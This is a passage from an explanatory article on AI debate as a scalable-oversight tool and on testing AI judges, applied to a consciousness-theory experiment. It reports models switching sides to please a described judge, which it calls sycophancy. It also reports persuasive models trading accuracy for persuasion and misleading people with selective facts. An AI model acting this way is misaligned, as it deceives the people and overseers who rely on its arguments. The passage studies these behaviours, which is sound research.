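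An informed judge can still be wrong, because the evidence may be incomplete. A judge can also give relevant reasons that are false. If a debater had invented the figure of 123 electrodes, the judge's answer would sound just as good, so an organiser has to check the debaters' claims as well as the judge's reasoning.

### Debates on questions with no right answer

*AI safety via debate* rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In most experiments, "lying" has meant defending the answer marked wrong, even if the debater would have chosen that answer itself. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* instead used subjective questions and compared models arguing for and against their own beliefs. Most of the questions were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction.

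The researchers counted an answer as a model's belief if the model gave it consistently. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) 300 questions five times each and took the most common answer. Then they reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145. This made the beliefs easier to measure, but it removed the questions that the models answered inconsistently, which are probably the most like an open scientific dispute.

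Before some debates, researchers let a model choose its side. They told it to persuade the judge and described a judge who would probably disagree with it. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might face a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge would prefer, but they rarely abandoned their own beliefs when they were given no description of the judge.

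The paper calls this sycophancy, though a model told to win has an obvious reason to pick the side its audience likes. The study can't show whether the tactic works, because the description of the judge appeared only in the debaters' instructions. The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective. The switching is still a good reason to assign sides when the judge has known sympathies. If both debaters could choose, a judge known to favour IIT might hear two cases for IIT.

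All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. The researchers take this as evidence that lying is harder, but the judge's own beliefs could be a simpler explanation. In the simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of trials on average, whichever models were arguing. The debaters also shared many moral priorities, such as putting the law above a promise. If the judge shared them too, a debater defending its own belief was usually defending something the judge already accepted. The researchers themselves suspect that the judge's prior beliefs substantially influenced the verdicts.

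They then gave another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments that the same debater had written for opposite sides. It rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported, even though those arguments won less often. The researchers suggest that arguing against a belief may take more elaborate reasoning, as lying does for people, but they question how far this comparison applies to AI.

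A judge's rating of argument quality is a poor guide to what influenced it, and can even contradict its own answer. In six of the 50 debates in Mester's *Arguing for the Truth?*, the judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered "true" but declared the debater arguing for "false" the winner, although its instructions ruled this out. Organisers should ask the judge separately for a probability and for an opinion of the arguments.

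### Agent score difference

A judge's accuracy can be misleading even with an answer key. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a procedure called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models usually choose correctly on easy questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 90% of the time in a test on school mathematics. Judges using OpenTrust would therefore be very accurate on such questions, but they would believe a model that lied just as readily.

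They also object to the usual comparisons, because consultancy is easy to beat and a judge who answers alone may have less information than one who has read a debate.

Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much better a model does by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after a model argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after a model argues for that. The two come from separate sessions, so they need not add up to 1. If a judge believes a truthful consultant with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs is about 0.29. The judge is gullible, but the model still scores slightly higher by being honest. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference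 is zero, as it should be when the model gains nothing by being honest.

In a debate where identical models write at the same time, the judge reads the same arguments whichever debater we are scoring, so the two probabilities add up to 1. The measure then gives the same information as the judge's score on the right answer. The measure is more useful for comparing debate with other procedures. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried it on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and calculators for some of the debaters. Debate scored highest, while consultancy scored below a judge working alone. The ranking is tentative because this was a small demonstration with a single judge.

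The measure can't be used on an open dispute, because it requires knowing which answer is true. Suppose the 0.8 was for IIT and the 0.6 for GNWT. The agent score difference is +0.29 if IIT is true and −0.29 if GNWT is true. An organiser could still report that arguing for IIT scores higher with this judge, which would be useful to know before training a model on the judge's verdicts. But it could score higher because the evidence supports IIT or because the judge is biased towards it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also acknowledge that procedures that do well on their benchmark may work only where the truth is available.

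### Persuasion and accuracy

Debate would be safer if the methods that make a model persuasive also made it accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position, and then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims.

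Models persuaded people more when instructed to supply facts and evidence than when instructed to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. But the instruction to supply facts also made the most persuasive models less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was given that instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. When the researchers used a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least a dozen possible replies, open-source models moved opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points, but their share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points.

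False claims don't seem to have made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but didn't persuade more people. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy probably arises because a model that has to produce many facts gets more of them wrong. Training models to imitate successful conversations avoided the trade-off, making them more accurate and no less persuasive.

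Quantity also explains much of AI's advantage over people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with the debaters' 54, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

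Listeners could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. A debate organiser therefore shouldn't count a judge's report of learning a great deal, even if sincere, as evidence that the judge is informed.

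Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, compared how well AI persuades people towards and away from false beliefs. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between these changes was not statistically significant. Large changes were more often towards the truth, with 16% of participants moving at least 40 points away from a theory and only 7% moving that far towards one.

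The normal version of GPT-4o was also about equally persuasive when arguing for and against conspiracy theories. Telling it to use only accurate arguments cut its success in promoting the theories by roughly two-thirds, with no clear loss when it argued against them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't try to, and often ended up arguing against it while presenting accurate information. An organiser should probably give debaters the same instruction, though models vary in how readily they follow it. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories even without the instruction, while three other leading models usually agreed.

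Warning the judge is less promising. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a model argued against people's conspiracy beliefs, and telling them beforehand that it would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. The only change tested that credibly weakened the model's effect was stopping it from using facts. So people respond to evidence, but also to false statements that look like it.

These conversations had only one persuader, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. An opponent might have exposed the false claims, but none of these studies tested that, and an opponent with 100 words can't answer 37 claims. Rahman and colleagues were encouraged that their debaters relied mostly on evidence, but the persuasion studies suggest that this is encouraging only if someone checks the evidence. Limiting the number of factual claims per statement and requiring a source for each would give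 an opponent a fair chance to reply.

### Measures that need no answer key

Several measures can help an organiser tell whether a judge is informed. Some have a track record, while others are only proposals.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Swap which model argues which side | Tried for ranking debaters; a proposal as a test of the judge |
| See whether the judge's starting belief predicts the change | Tried on language models |
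| Ask for both cases, the central disagreement and what would reverse the verdict | Proposal |
| Remove the judge's stated reason and ask again | Proposal |
| Repeat the debate with other judges | Tried |
| Check the debaters' subclaims | Tried on persuasive conversations |
| Test which subclaims the judge has learned | Proposal |
| Mix in disputes already settled | Proposal, though a related experiment tested feedback |

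### The swap test

In a swap test, two models debate the same question twice and exchange sides in between. A judge who responds only to the merits of the case should give roughly the same verdict both times. Let *p*₁ be the probability the judge gives to theory A when the stronger model argues for it, and *p*₂ the probability when that model argues against it. Then

shift that follows the theory = (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2 − starting belief

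shift that follows the debater = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)/2

Here are three invented judges who all start at 0.50:

| Judge | Stronger model for A | Stronger model against A | Mean | Shift that follows the theory | Shift that follows the debater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.525 | 0.025 | 0.275 |
| Ben | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Cleo | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Ana and Ben gave the same verdict in the first debate, so an organiser who stopped there could not have told them apart. After the swap, Ana's mean was almost back at her starting point. Nearly all her movement came from who was arguing, so the organiser shouldn't report 0.80 as her opinion of theory A. Ben's verdict barely depended on who was arguing.

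The starting belief is essential. If Ben had started at 0.75, the same two verdicts would show that the debates had taught him nothing on balance. The judge in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* may have been in a similar position, repeatedly choosing the same side because it agreed with that side from the start. Cleo may have weighed the arguments and found them equal, or she may not have read them.

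One pair of debates isn't enough, because verdicts vary from run to run. If a judge's probabilities typically vary by 0.15, *p*₁ and *p*₂ will typically differ by around 0.2 by chance when there is one debate on each side. With ten on each side, this gap falls to about 0.07. An AI judge can start each debate with no memory of the last one, but a person can't, so human judges have to be split at random into two groups, and the result describes the groups instead of any one judge.

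Even a large gap doesn't prove that the judge was swayed by rhetoric. The stronger model may have found a real weakness in GNWT in one debate and a real weakness in IIT in the other, while the weaker model missed both. The judge would then have responded to good but incomplete reasons each time. To check, the organiser can give a new judge the evidence from both debates in one neutral list. If that judge ends up near the mean, the two sets of evidence probably balance.

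A small gap can also mislead, because swapping sides cancels the differences between two models but not what they have in common. If both were trained on a literature that favours GNWT, both may argue better for GNWT, and the verdict will stay the same after the swap. The organiser can check for this by measuring the debaters' beliefs with repeated and reworded questions, and should include at least one model that leans the other way, if one exists. Two copies of the same model are a poor choice for this test because neither is stronger than the other.

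In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, models argued both sides of questions that have no answer key, so that researchers could rank them as debaters. In the simultaneous debates, o3 won 80% of its debates against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 61% against Claude Sonnet 4. If only the merits of the two sides had mattered, each model would have won half. The same data could be used to measure how easily a judge is swayed.

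### Can we predict the change in advance?

A judge can also fail by clinging to a starting belief. A rational judge who is 70% sure of a theory can't expect a debate to leave them surer on average. If they did expect it, they should be surer already. So over many questions, a judge's starting beliefs should not predict which way those beliefs will change.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this principle into a measure. They fit a line through many questions:

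change in belief = *M* × starting belief + constant

The slope *M* is the Martingale score. A positive score means the judge tends to move further in the direction it already leaned. If *M* is 0.2, the judge will move, on average, 12 points further upwards on questions where it began at 80% than on those where it began at 20%.

They tested language models on forecasts, on contested opinions from an online forum and on whether a conference would accept a paper. In some tests a model reasoned alone, and in others it debated a copy of itself. Positive scores were common. On questions with known answers, higher scores were associated with lower accuracy, which suggests that the score is also informative on questions without known answers.

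AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* behaved similarly. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who read the same debates became more committed to whichever belief they had been instructed to hold. Accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.1% among judges instructed to hold a true belief and fell from 10.9% to 3.9% among those instructed to hold a false one.

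The score detects stubbornness, but it can miss a judge who is easily led. Ana follows whichever debater is stronger. If the organiser assigns the sides at random, her changes in belief are unrelated to her starting beliefs, so her score will be close to zero. The score also needs many separate questions, so it can describe a judge's habits but can't test a single verdict on GNWT. On one question, good evidence should bring people who start far apart closer together, so the line would slope downwards even if they all reasoned well.

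### Asking for reasons, then removing them

A judge who ignores the debate passes both of these tests, so an organiser also needs evidence that the judge used the arguments. The simplest approach is to have the judge write down the best case for each side, the central disagreement and the result that would reverse the verdict. The debaters, or theorists from each camp, can say whether the judge has described their case fairly. In the offset dispute, a judge who thinks the two sides disagree about the recordings has probably misunderstood it, since both can accept the recordings and still disagree about whether participants noticed the image disappear.

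The weakness of using summaries as a test is that a judge can describe an argument well without being influenced by it. A language model can write two excellent summaries and then choose a side because its case is longer. Theorists may also reject a fair summary because they dislike the verdict, so the organiser should collect their opinions of the summaries before revealing the verdict.

With an AI judge, the organiser can test the stated reason for a verdict by editing the debate. If the stated reason is the 123 electrodes that responded when the image appeared, the organiser can remove every mention of them and show the edited debate to a new copy of the judge. The verdict should move back towards GNWT, because there is now less reason to think the electrodes could have detected a response. The organiser can also change only the length or confidence of the writing, which should make little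 difference. If changing the style affects the verdict more than removing the evidence does, the stated reason isn't what drove the verdict.

This comes close to a direct test of the definition of an informed judge, but nobody seems to have tried it on debates about open scientific questions. The test also has limits, because removing a fact can leave a later reply that makes no sense, and a judge with two good reasons may not change its view when it loses one. It also can't detect a false reason. Costello and colleagues gave participants a correction after a model had misled them, and belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. Those participants were responsive to evidence, since they changed their minds for stated reasons and changed them back when they heard the reasons were false, but they were still misinformed until the correction.

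### Repeating the debate with other judges

If ten judges independently reach the same verdict, the verdict probably doesn't depend on one judge's mood or quirks. But agreement shows only that the result is repeatable, and judges who make the same mistakes will also agree on wrong answers.

AI judges often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 83 cases in which a specialised judging model was confidently wrong, and in 82 of them the middle verdict of three general language models was wrong in the same way. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than its best possible single judge.

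A standard formula shows why adding judges helps so little. If the errors of *n* judges have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as precise as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.9, three judges are worth about 1.07 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only 1.11. Repeating a debate with copies of one model is a good way to reduce random variation in a swap test, but it provides almost no independent support for the verdict.

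### Checking the smaller claims

Many claims in a debate have answers even when the main question doesn't. An organiser can check how many electrodes showed a response or what the preregistration required, and publish the share of each debater's claims that were accurate. This is practical on a large scale. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, accuracy ratings from a model with web access correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The political claims in that study may be easier to check than claims about gamma-band synchrony, so specialists should review a sample.

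A debater can still mislead with accurate claims. Costello and colleagues found that most of what GPT-4o said in favour of conspiracy theories was accurate, even without the instruction to be truthful. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the normal version of GPT-4o still raised belief by 11.5 points. It seems to have chosen suggestive facts and left out the context. A GNWT debater could do the same by saying that the prefrontal cortex carried information about an image's category even when the category was irrelevant to the task. That is true, but it omits that researchers failed to find information about the image's orientation there. The organiser should let the opponent name the most important omission, and check that too.

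The organiser could also test the judge's knowledge of these smaller claims by asking ten factual questions about Cogitate, which the debaters haven't seen, before and after the debate. If the judge gets five right both times but moves 30 points against GNWT, there is little sign that learning caused the change. An improvement from five to nine would be more reassuring, although the judge could have learned the facts and still based the decision on the debaters' style. The questions should include facts that help each side, or a judge who heard a one-sided debate could still score highly.

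### Mixing in settled disputes

An organiser can also mix disputes that scientists have already settled with the open ones, without telling the judge which are which. Unlike a separate test beforehand, this shows how the judge performs under the same conditions as the real debate.

It is harder to decide whether to tell judges how they did. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI adviser, which argued for right or wrong answers. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, an adviser with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21%. Without feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. People evidently couldn't tell from the conversations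 alone which adviser to trust.

Feedback may have taught judges whom to trust without making them better at judging arguments. A good record increased their trust in a hint given without any argument about as much as it increased their trust in a conversation. That lesson would be harmful in a debate with assigned sides, because a model that was right about the last dispute may have been told to defend the wrong side of the next. Jones and colleagues give organisers a reason to train judges with feedback, but organisers should change the debaters' names and sides each time so that judges have to learn from the arguments.

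Settled disputes are also hard to disguise, because an AI judge may have read how they ended and a specialist will recognise them. The organiser could instead use simulated experiments with a known cause, but these lack the conflicting documents and changing predictions that make the dispute over GNWT difficult. Scientists usually settle a dispute because decisive evidence arrives, so a judge who does well on settled disputes may still struggle when the evidence is mixed. A forecast avoids this problem, because the organiser can score it against a later experiment on the dispute the judge was asked about.

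## Running a debate on an experiment still under way

To score a judge's forecast on a live dispute, an organiser needs an experiment with public predictions and no public results yet. The study of GNWT and IIT in monkeys and mice fits. In February 2026 its team set out the plan in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, and no results seem to have appeared by early December. The debate described here uses the study's real predictions, but the judge is invented and the judge's numbers are illustrative.

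### The monkey and mouse study

Cogitate could only observe the brain. The new study records from single neurons and also interferes with the prefrontal cortex, so it can test whether the back of the brain depends on the front.

The team inserts thin probes called Neuropixels into prefrontal, parietal and sensory areas of two macaques and up to 20 mice. Each probe should record 50 to 200 neurons per session. The monkeys look for a particular face or object and report it with an eye movement. One group of mice licks for water when a vertical grating appears, and the other when a low tone sounds. Each group also gets stimuli of the other kind, which it can ignore. In mice, the team decodes only these ignored stimuli, so that activity linked to licking or reward can't explain the result.

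In some sessions, the team disturbs the prefrontal cortex for the first half-second after an ignored stimulus appears. In mice, light activates inhibitory neurons that silence the anterior cingulate and the orbitofrontal cortex. In monkeys, rapid electrical pulses disrupt activity. GNWT's supporters predict that the team will be able to decode less from parietal cortex in mice. The effect of the pulses is harder to foresee, so for monkeys they predict only that what the team can decode will change.

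| Question | GNWT passes if | IIT passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the content? | Prefrontal and parietal cortex both carry it | Parietal or sensory cortex carries more of it than prefrontal cortex |
| Does the back of the brain need the front? | Disturbing prefrontal cortex lowers parietal decoding in mice and changes it in monkeys | Decoding from parietal or sensory cortex stays above chance |
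| When is it there? | A stable pattern appears in prefrontal and parietal cortex soon after onset | A stable pattern lasts in parietal or sensory cortex as long as the stimulus |
| Which areas synchronise? | Prefrontal, parietal and sensory areas, in all three pairs, soon after onset | Sensory areas, for as long as the stimulus lasts |

For monkeys, a pass on decoding requires both the category of the image and its orientation, which removes an ambiguity in Cogitate's rule.

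The team plans to collect data until the Bayes factor reaches 10 for or against an effect. The protocol's text covers both directions, though its summary table lists only evidence for an effect. Each monkey contributes between 9 and 15 sessions, and each mouse up to four recordings per area. Checking the data repeatedly is fairly safe under this rule because, if there is no effect and the test's assumptions hold, the chance that the Bayes factor ever reaches 10 in favour of an effect is at most 1 in 10.

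The study can support GNWT's prediction about interference more strongly than it can contradict it, because strong evidence of no effect will be much harder to get than strong evidence of an effect. Suppose each session counts as one observation, as in the team's power calculation, and disturbing the prefrontal cortex makes no measured difference. The team's test would then favour "no difference" by only about 5 to 1 with the maximum of 30 monkey sessions, and by about 8 to 1 with 80 mouse recordings. The team calls anything from 3 to 10 moderate evidence.

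Expectations for the project have become more modest. The grant record, Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Global Neuronal Workspace and Integrated Information Theories of Consciousness*, promised "definitive evidence supporting one major theory of consciousness over the other", but the protocol rules out treating the results as definitive proof for or against any theory. In the foundation's *Global Workspace vs. Integrated Information* (2025), the project's leader, Yuri Saalmann, suggested that the theories might merge or that their supporters might revise them. At the time, the team expected the experiments to take about two years, so an organiser probably still has time to collect forecasts.

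### Choosing a question

A useful question has an uncertain answer, and at least one side should lose something if it is wrong. That excludes the offset response, to which GNWT's supporters are only weakly committed in this study. It also excludes whether the back of the brain carries any information while the prefrontal cortex is silent, because almost everyone expects that it will. The effect of silencing on parietal cortex in mice is a better choice:

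*In mice, will silencing the prefrontal cortex lower the accuracy of decoding the ignored stimulus from parietal neurons, 0.15 to 0.4 seconds after it appears, with a Bayes factor above 10?*

Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) have committed to the prediction that decoding accuracy will fall. Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) have committed only to some information surviving in parietal or sensory cortex, so both theories can pass. If accuracy fell from 85% to 70%, with chance at 50%, GNWT would pass because accuracy fell, and IIT would pass because it stayed above chance.

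| Result in mice | GNWT | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Parietal decoding does not change | Does not pass | Passes |
| It falls but stays above chance | Passes | Passes |
| It falls to chance, but sensory decoding survives | Passes | Passes |
| Parietal and sensory decoding both fall to chance | Passes | Does not pass |
| Parietal decoding improves | Does not pass | Passes |

The organiser then enters each side's commitments in the dated record. In one place the protocol's wording of GNWT's prediction allows parietal decoding to rise or fall, but the pass rule for mice requires a fall. The pass rule should take precedence. GNWT's supporters also expect sensory areas to keep their information during the short period before ignition. The record should include this expectation, although no pass rule mentions it, because if sensory information fell at once, silencing would probably have disturbed hearing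 or vision in general, and a fall in parietal cortex would be poor evidence of lost ignition.

The organiser also has to decide which results count as a "no". Here, any Bayes factor below 10 does, but the record should note whether the evidence favoured no effect or was inconclusive. The question needs a deadline too, perhaps the end of 2028. If there is no result by then, the question should go unscored.

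The team may have to change its method. The protocol already allows longer silencing if the light makes the animals lick, and a different strain of mice if the first technique fails. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* sensibly requires both laboratories and the three theory leads to agree to each amendment and publish the reason. A debate organiser could adopt the same rule for changes to the question.

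### The procedure

1. The organiser publishes the question, the scoring rule, the commitments and a fixed set of documents, all with a date.
2. Each debater privately gives a probability before learning which side it will argue.
3. The judge reads the question and the commitments and gives a starting probability.
4. One model argues yes and another argues no. They write their openings without seeing each other's, and then each writes one reply. Software checks every quotation.
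5. The judge may ask either debater for a number, a source or a definition.
6. The judge gives a second probability, the main reason for it, and a finding that would reverse it.
7. The models swap sides and argue again before new judges. The organiser repeats both versions, perhaps ten times each.
8. Other judges read the same documents without a debate, and a further group reads a neutral review of them.
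9. The organiser publishes every probability before the results appear, and scores them all afterwards.

The debaters argue about what the result will be, not which theory is true. A model arguing no may use GNWT's claims if they help, and a model arguing yes doesn't have to defend the theory.

An AI judge should be free to use what it already knows. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the researchers told AI judges to rely only on an assigned belief and the debaters' arguments. That restriction made sense for measuring the effect of the debate, but a judge forecasting an experiment's result needs background knowledge, such as how often silencing one brain area changes activity in another.

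### The arguments

Both sides could cite *Distinct roles of prefrontal subregion feedback to the primary visual cortex* (Ährlund-Richter, Osako and colleagues, 2025), a mouse study of the signals sent to visual cortex by the two areas the team will silence. Signals from one of these areas, the anterior cingulate, strengthened visual coding by an amount that depended on the animal's arousal and the contrast of the image. The yes side would cite this finding because silencing an area that strengthens coding should make decoding worse.

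Signals from the orbitofrontal cortex had the opposite effect and weakened the coding of high-contrast images. The no side would point out that the new study's gratings have full contrast, so the effects of silencing both areas at once might cancel out.

The judge should not give the paper too much weight on either side. It concerns primary visual cortex, while the question is about parietal cortex. It also provides no direct evidence about the mice trained on gratings, because the stimuli those mice ignore are tones.

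The no side can also argue that trained mice may pay so little attention to ignored stimuli that the stimuli never reach the workspace, in which case silencing would have no ignition to prevent. Naccache and his co-authors on the protocol assume that the mice consciously perceive these stimuli, because the stimuli are strong, long and have no competition. The no side can dispute that assumption. GNWT's supporters accepted it, so they could not fairly blame a null result on its failure unless they had said so in the record.

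The debaters could also argue about whether the study can detect a fall. The team based its minimum of nine sessions on pilot data showing how well a program could decode stimuli from sensory cortex. The calculation assumed a very large effect, 1.93 standard deviations, but a fall caused by silencing could be much smaller. The yes side would reply that the team will continue past nine sessions if the evidence is still weak.

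Suppose the judges start with a 50% forecast for yes. Their average forecast rises to 75% when the stronger model argues yes, and to 65% when it argues no. Most of the rise therefore doesn't depend on which side the stronger model argues, and the organiser records the mean of the two, 0.70, as the forecast after debate.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the squared error of a probability:

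Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | If decoding falls | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After the debate, 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

Moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 after the debate improves the score by 0.16 (from 0.25 to 0.09) if decoding falls, but worsens it by 0.24 if it doesn't. The move therefore improves the expected score only if the real chance of a fall is above 60%, the midpoint of the two forecasts.

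The organiser should publish the scoring formula, because researchers use the name "Brier score" for different rules. The prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), for example, adds one point to the penalty for a wrong answer, so a wrong answer given with 50% confidence loses 1.25 points instead of 0.25.

An organiser can learn very little from one question. Suppose debate always moved judges from 50% to 70% confidence in one side, and that side proved right 70% of the time. The average gain would be only 0.04 per question, but each result would be either a gain of 0.16 or a loss of 0.24. The organiser would need about 85 independent questions before the expected gain was twice its standard error. The animal study has 15 planned tests, most of them in both species, but they are far from independent because they share the same animals.

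Other unfinished experiments, such as Cogitate's video game and the blind-spot study, could supply more questions. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* also cites two earlier studies that found little or no distortion of space there, so debaters would have some past results to argue from. In another experiment from the same collaboration, described in *Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics*, researchers will silence part of a mouse's visual cortex that isn't responding to the stimuli and test whether the animal's perception of their layout changes. Together, these experiments would still supply far fewer than 85 independent questions, so an organiser would have to include experiments from other fields.

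AI models are already good at general forecasting. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), OpenAI's o3 had a Brier score of 0.135 (lower is better), between the human scores of 0.149 and 0.121 from two other studies. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different questions. The best AI forecasters have since matched professionals on general questions. But predicting inflation or a bankruptcy is quite different from predicting what a group of neurons will do, and someone would have to test whether the skill carries over. The right comparison for judges who saw the debate is the judges who only read the documents, since both groups forecast the same event from the same evidence.

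### What the result would say about the theories

A judge can forecast the experiment well and learn almost nothing about which theory is true. Suppose the judge gives GNWT and IIT a 50% chance each. Before the debate, the judge puts the chance of a fall at 65% if GNWT is true and 35% if IIT is true, so the forecast is the average, 50%. The debaters then discuss the signals that the two prefrontal areas send to visual cortex, and the judge decides that silencing would probably disturb parietal cortex whichever theory is right. The two chances rise to 80% and 60%, which raises the forecast to 70% but leaves the judge's belief in GNWT at 50%.

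If decoding does fall, the Bayes factor in favour of GNWT is 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.33. The judge's belief in GNWT rises from 50% to 57%, even though the forecast was a good one. The expected information gain shows how little the judge could have hoped to learn:

expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the result

We can measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The experiment would remove about 0.035 bits of the judge's uncertainty about the theories. An experiment whose result had a 90% chance under one theory and a 10% chance under the other would remove 0.53 bits, about fifteen times as much.

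People also disagree about what decoding from prefrontal cortex shows. Block notes in *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?* that some commentators have taken the results to confirm theories that give that area a central role in consciousness, while others have taken the same results to challenge those theories.

A newer finding makes decoding results harder to interpret. When each eye sees a different image, a person usually perceives only one at a time. The Transmitter's *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (2026) describes recordings from macaques and people viewing images this way. Neurons in prefrontal and inferotemporal cortex (a visual area) switched between representing the perceived image and the suppressed one about every 60 milliseconds. If prefrontal neurons also represent images that nobody perceives, decoding an image from them can't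 by itself show that it was consciously perceived. A fall in parietal decoding might likewise reflect a loss of unconscious processing.

Both theories may also be false. This is less of a problem for a debate about the result than for a debate about which theory is true, because decoding will either fall or not even if both are false. But when the judge uses the result to update beliefs about the theories, "neither" should be one of the options. If the judge starts by giving GNWT, IIT and "neither" a probability of one third each, and a fall is 70% likely under "neither" (between the figures for GNWT and IIT), "neither" would still have a probability of one third after a fall.

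### Debaters who already know the result

If a debater has seen the result, the forecast is worthless as a test. The team has to calculate Bayes factors during the experiment, and the protocol doesn't blind the researchers to the experimental conditions, so some of them will know which way the results are leaning long before publication. They may mention this in a talk, and a model with web access could find it. Members of the team should therefore not act as judges.

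*Pilot data and analysis code for Gibbons, McBride, Venkatasubbaiahm, et al. 2024* is already public and contains related recordings from mice doing the task and responding to ignored stimuli. Its description doesn't mention silencing, so the files probably don't reveal the answer, but they show how accurately a program can decode the stimuli in normal conditions. Either all the debaters and judges should have the files or none should.

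Using models trained before the experiment began and turning off web search would remove most of the risk. The private probabilities in step 2 are a further check. If a model gives 98% probability to an uncertain biological result before the debate, it may have had information about the outcome, and the organiser should investigate. Rehearsing the procedure on a published experiment, such as Cogitate's first, would be useful, but nobody should treat the score as evidence of forecasting skill.

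### What the debate should deliver

The organiser should publish a short statement instead of declaring a winner. It would begin with facts that both debaters accepted and the judge could check. In this example, those include the pass rules, the fact that both theories can pass, and the opposite effects of the two prefrontal areas on visual coding. The statement would then list the remaining disagreements, each with an experiment that bears on it.

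| Remaining disagreement | Experiment that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| Would a fall mean lost ignition or lost ordinary feedback? | Silence the two prefrontal areas separately, and check whether sensory coding falls before ignition |
| Do mice consciously perceive stimuli they ignore? | Surprise them with a reward for responding to one, and see whether they can |
| Does the result apply to animals with a larger prefrontal cortex? | Silence prefrontal areas in monkeys instead of stimulating them |
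| Does decodable information have to be conscious? | Silence prefrontal cortex while each eye sees a different image, and compare the perceived image with the suppressed one |

The statement would end with probabilities calculated under stated weights. These invented figures show how a 50% probability of GNWT would change, with IIT as the only alternative. The brackets give the chance of a fall if GNWT is true, then the chance if IIT is true.

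| Whose weights | GNWT if decoding falls | GNWT if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| GNWT's supporters (0.85, 0.40) | 68% | 20% |
| Neutral panel (0.80, 0.60) | 57% | 33% |
| IIT's supporters (0.90, 0.75) | 55% | 29% |

Under all three sets of weights, a failure would change the probability more than a success would. Readers and theorists can see this before the results arrive, which would make it harder for the theorists to call a fall in the probability decisive afterwards.

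Asking a model to list the remaining disagreements is not enough to find them. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models which factual questions their forecasts would depend on, then compared the answers with what many separate forecasts of the same event disagreed about. They used 59 basketball games and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' lists matched the real disagreements less often than a random shuffle did. Reading a single forecast worked better but still left many of the disagreements undetected.

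An organiser who has run 20 debates should compare the transcripts instead of asking one model for a summary. In Reber and colleagues' basketball forecasts, five of the nine runs produced 61% of the distinct disagreements and seven produced 83%, with no sign that nine runs were enough to find them all. However, the study mostly used small models, and a model's forecasts may disagree about different things than scientists do.

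### AI in scientific assessment, and the review article

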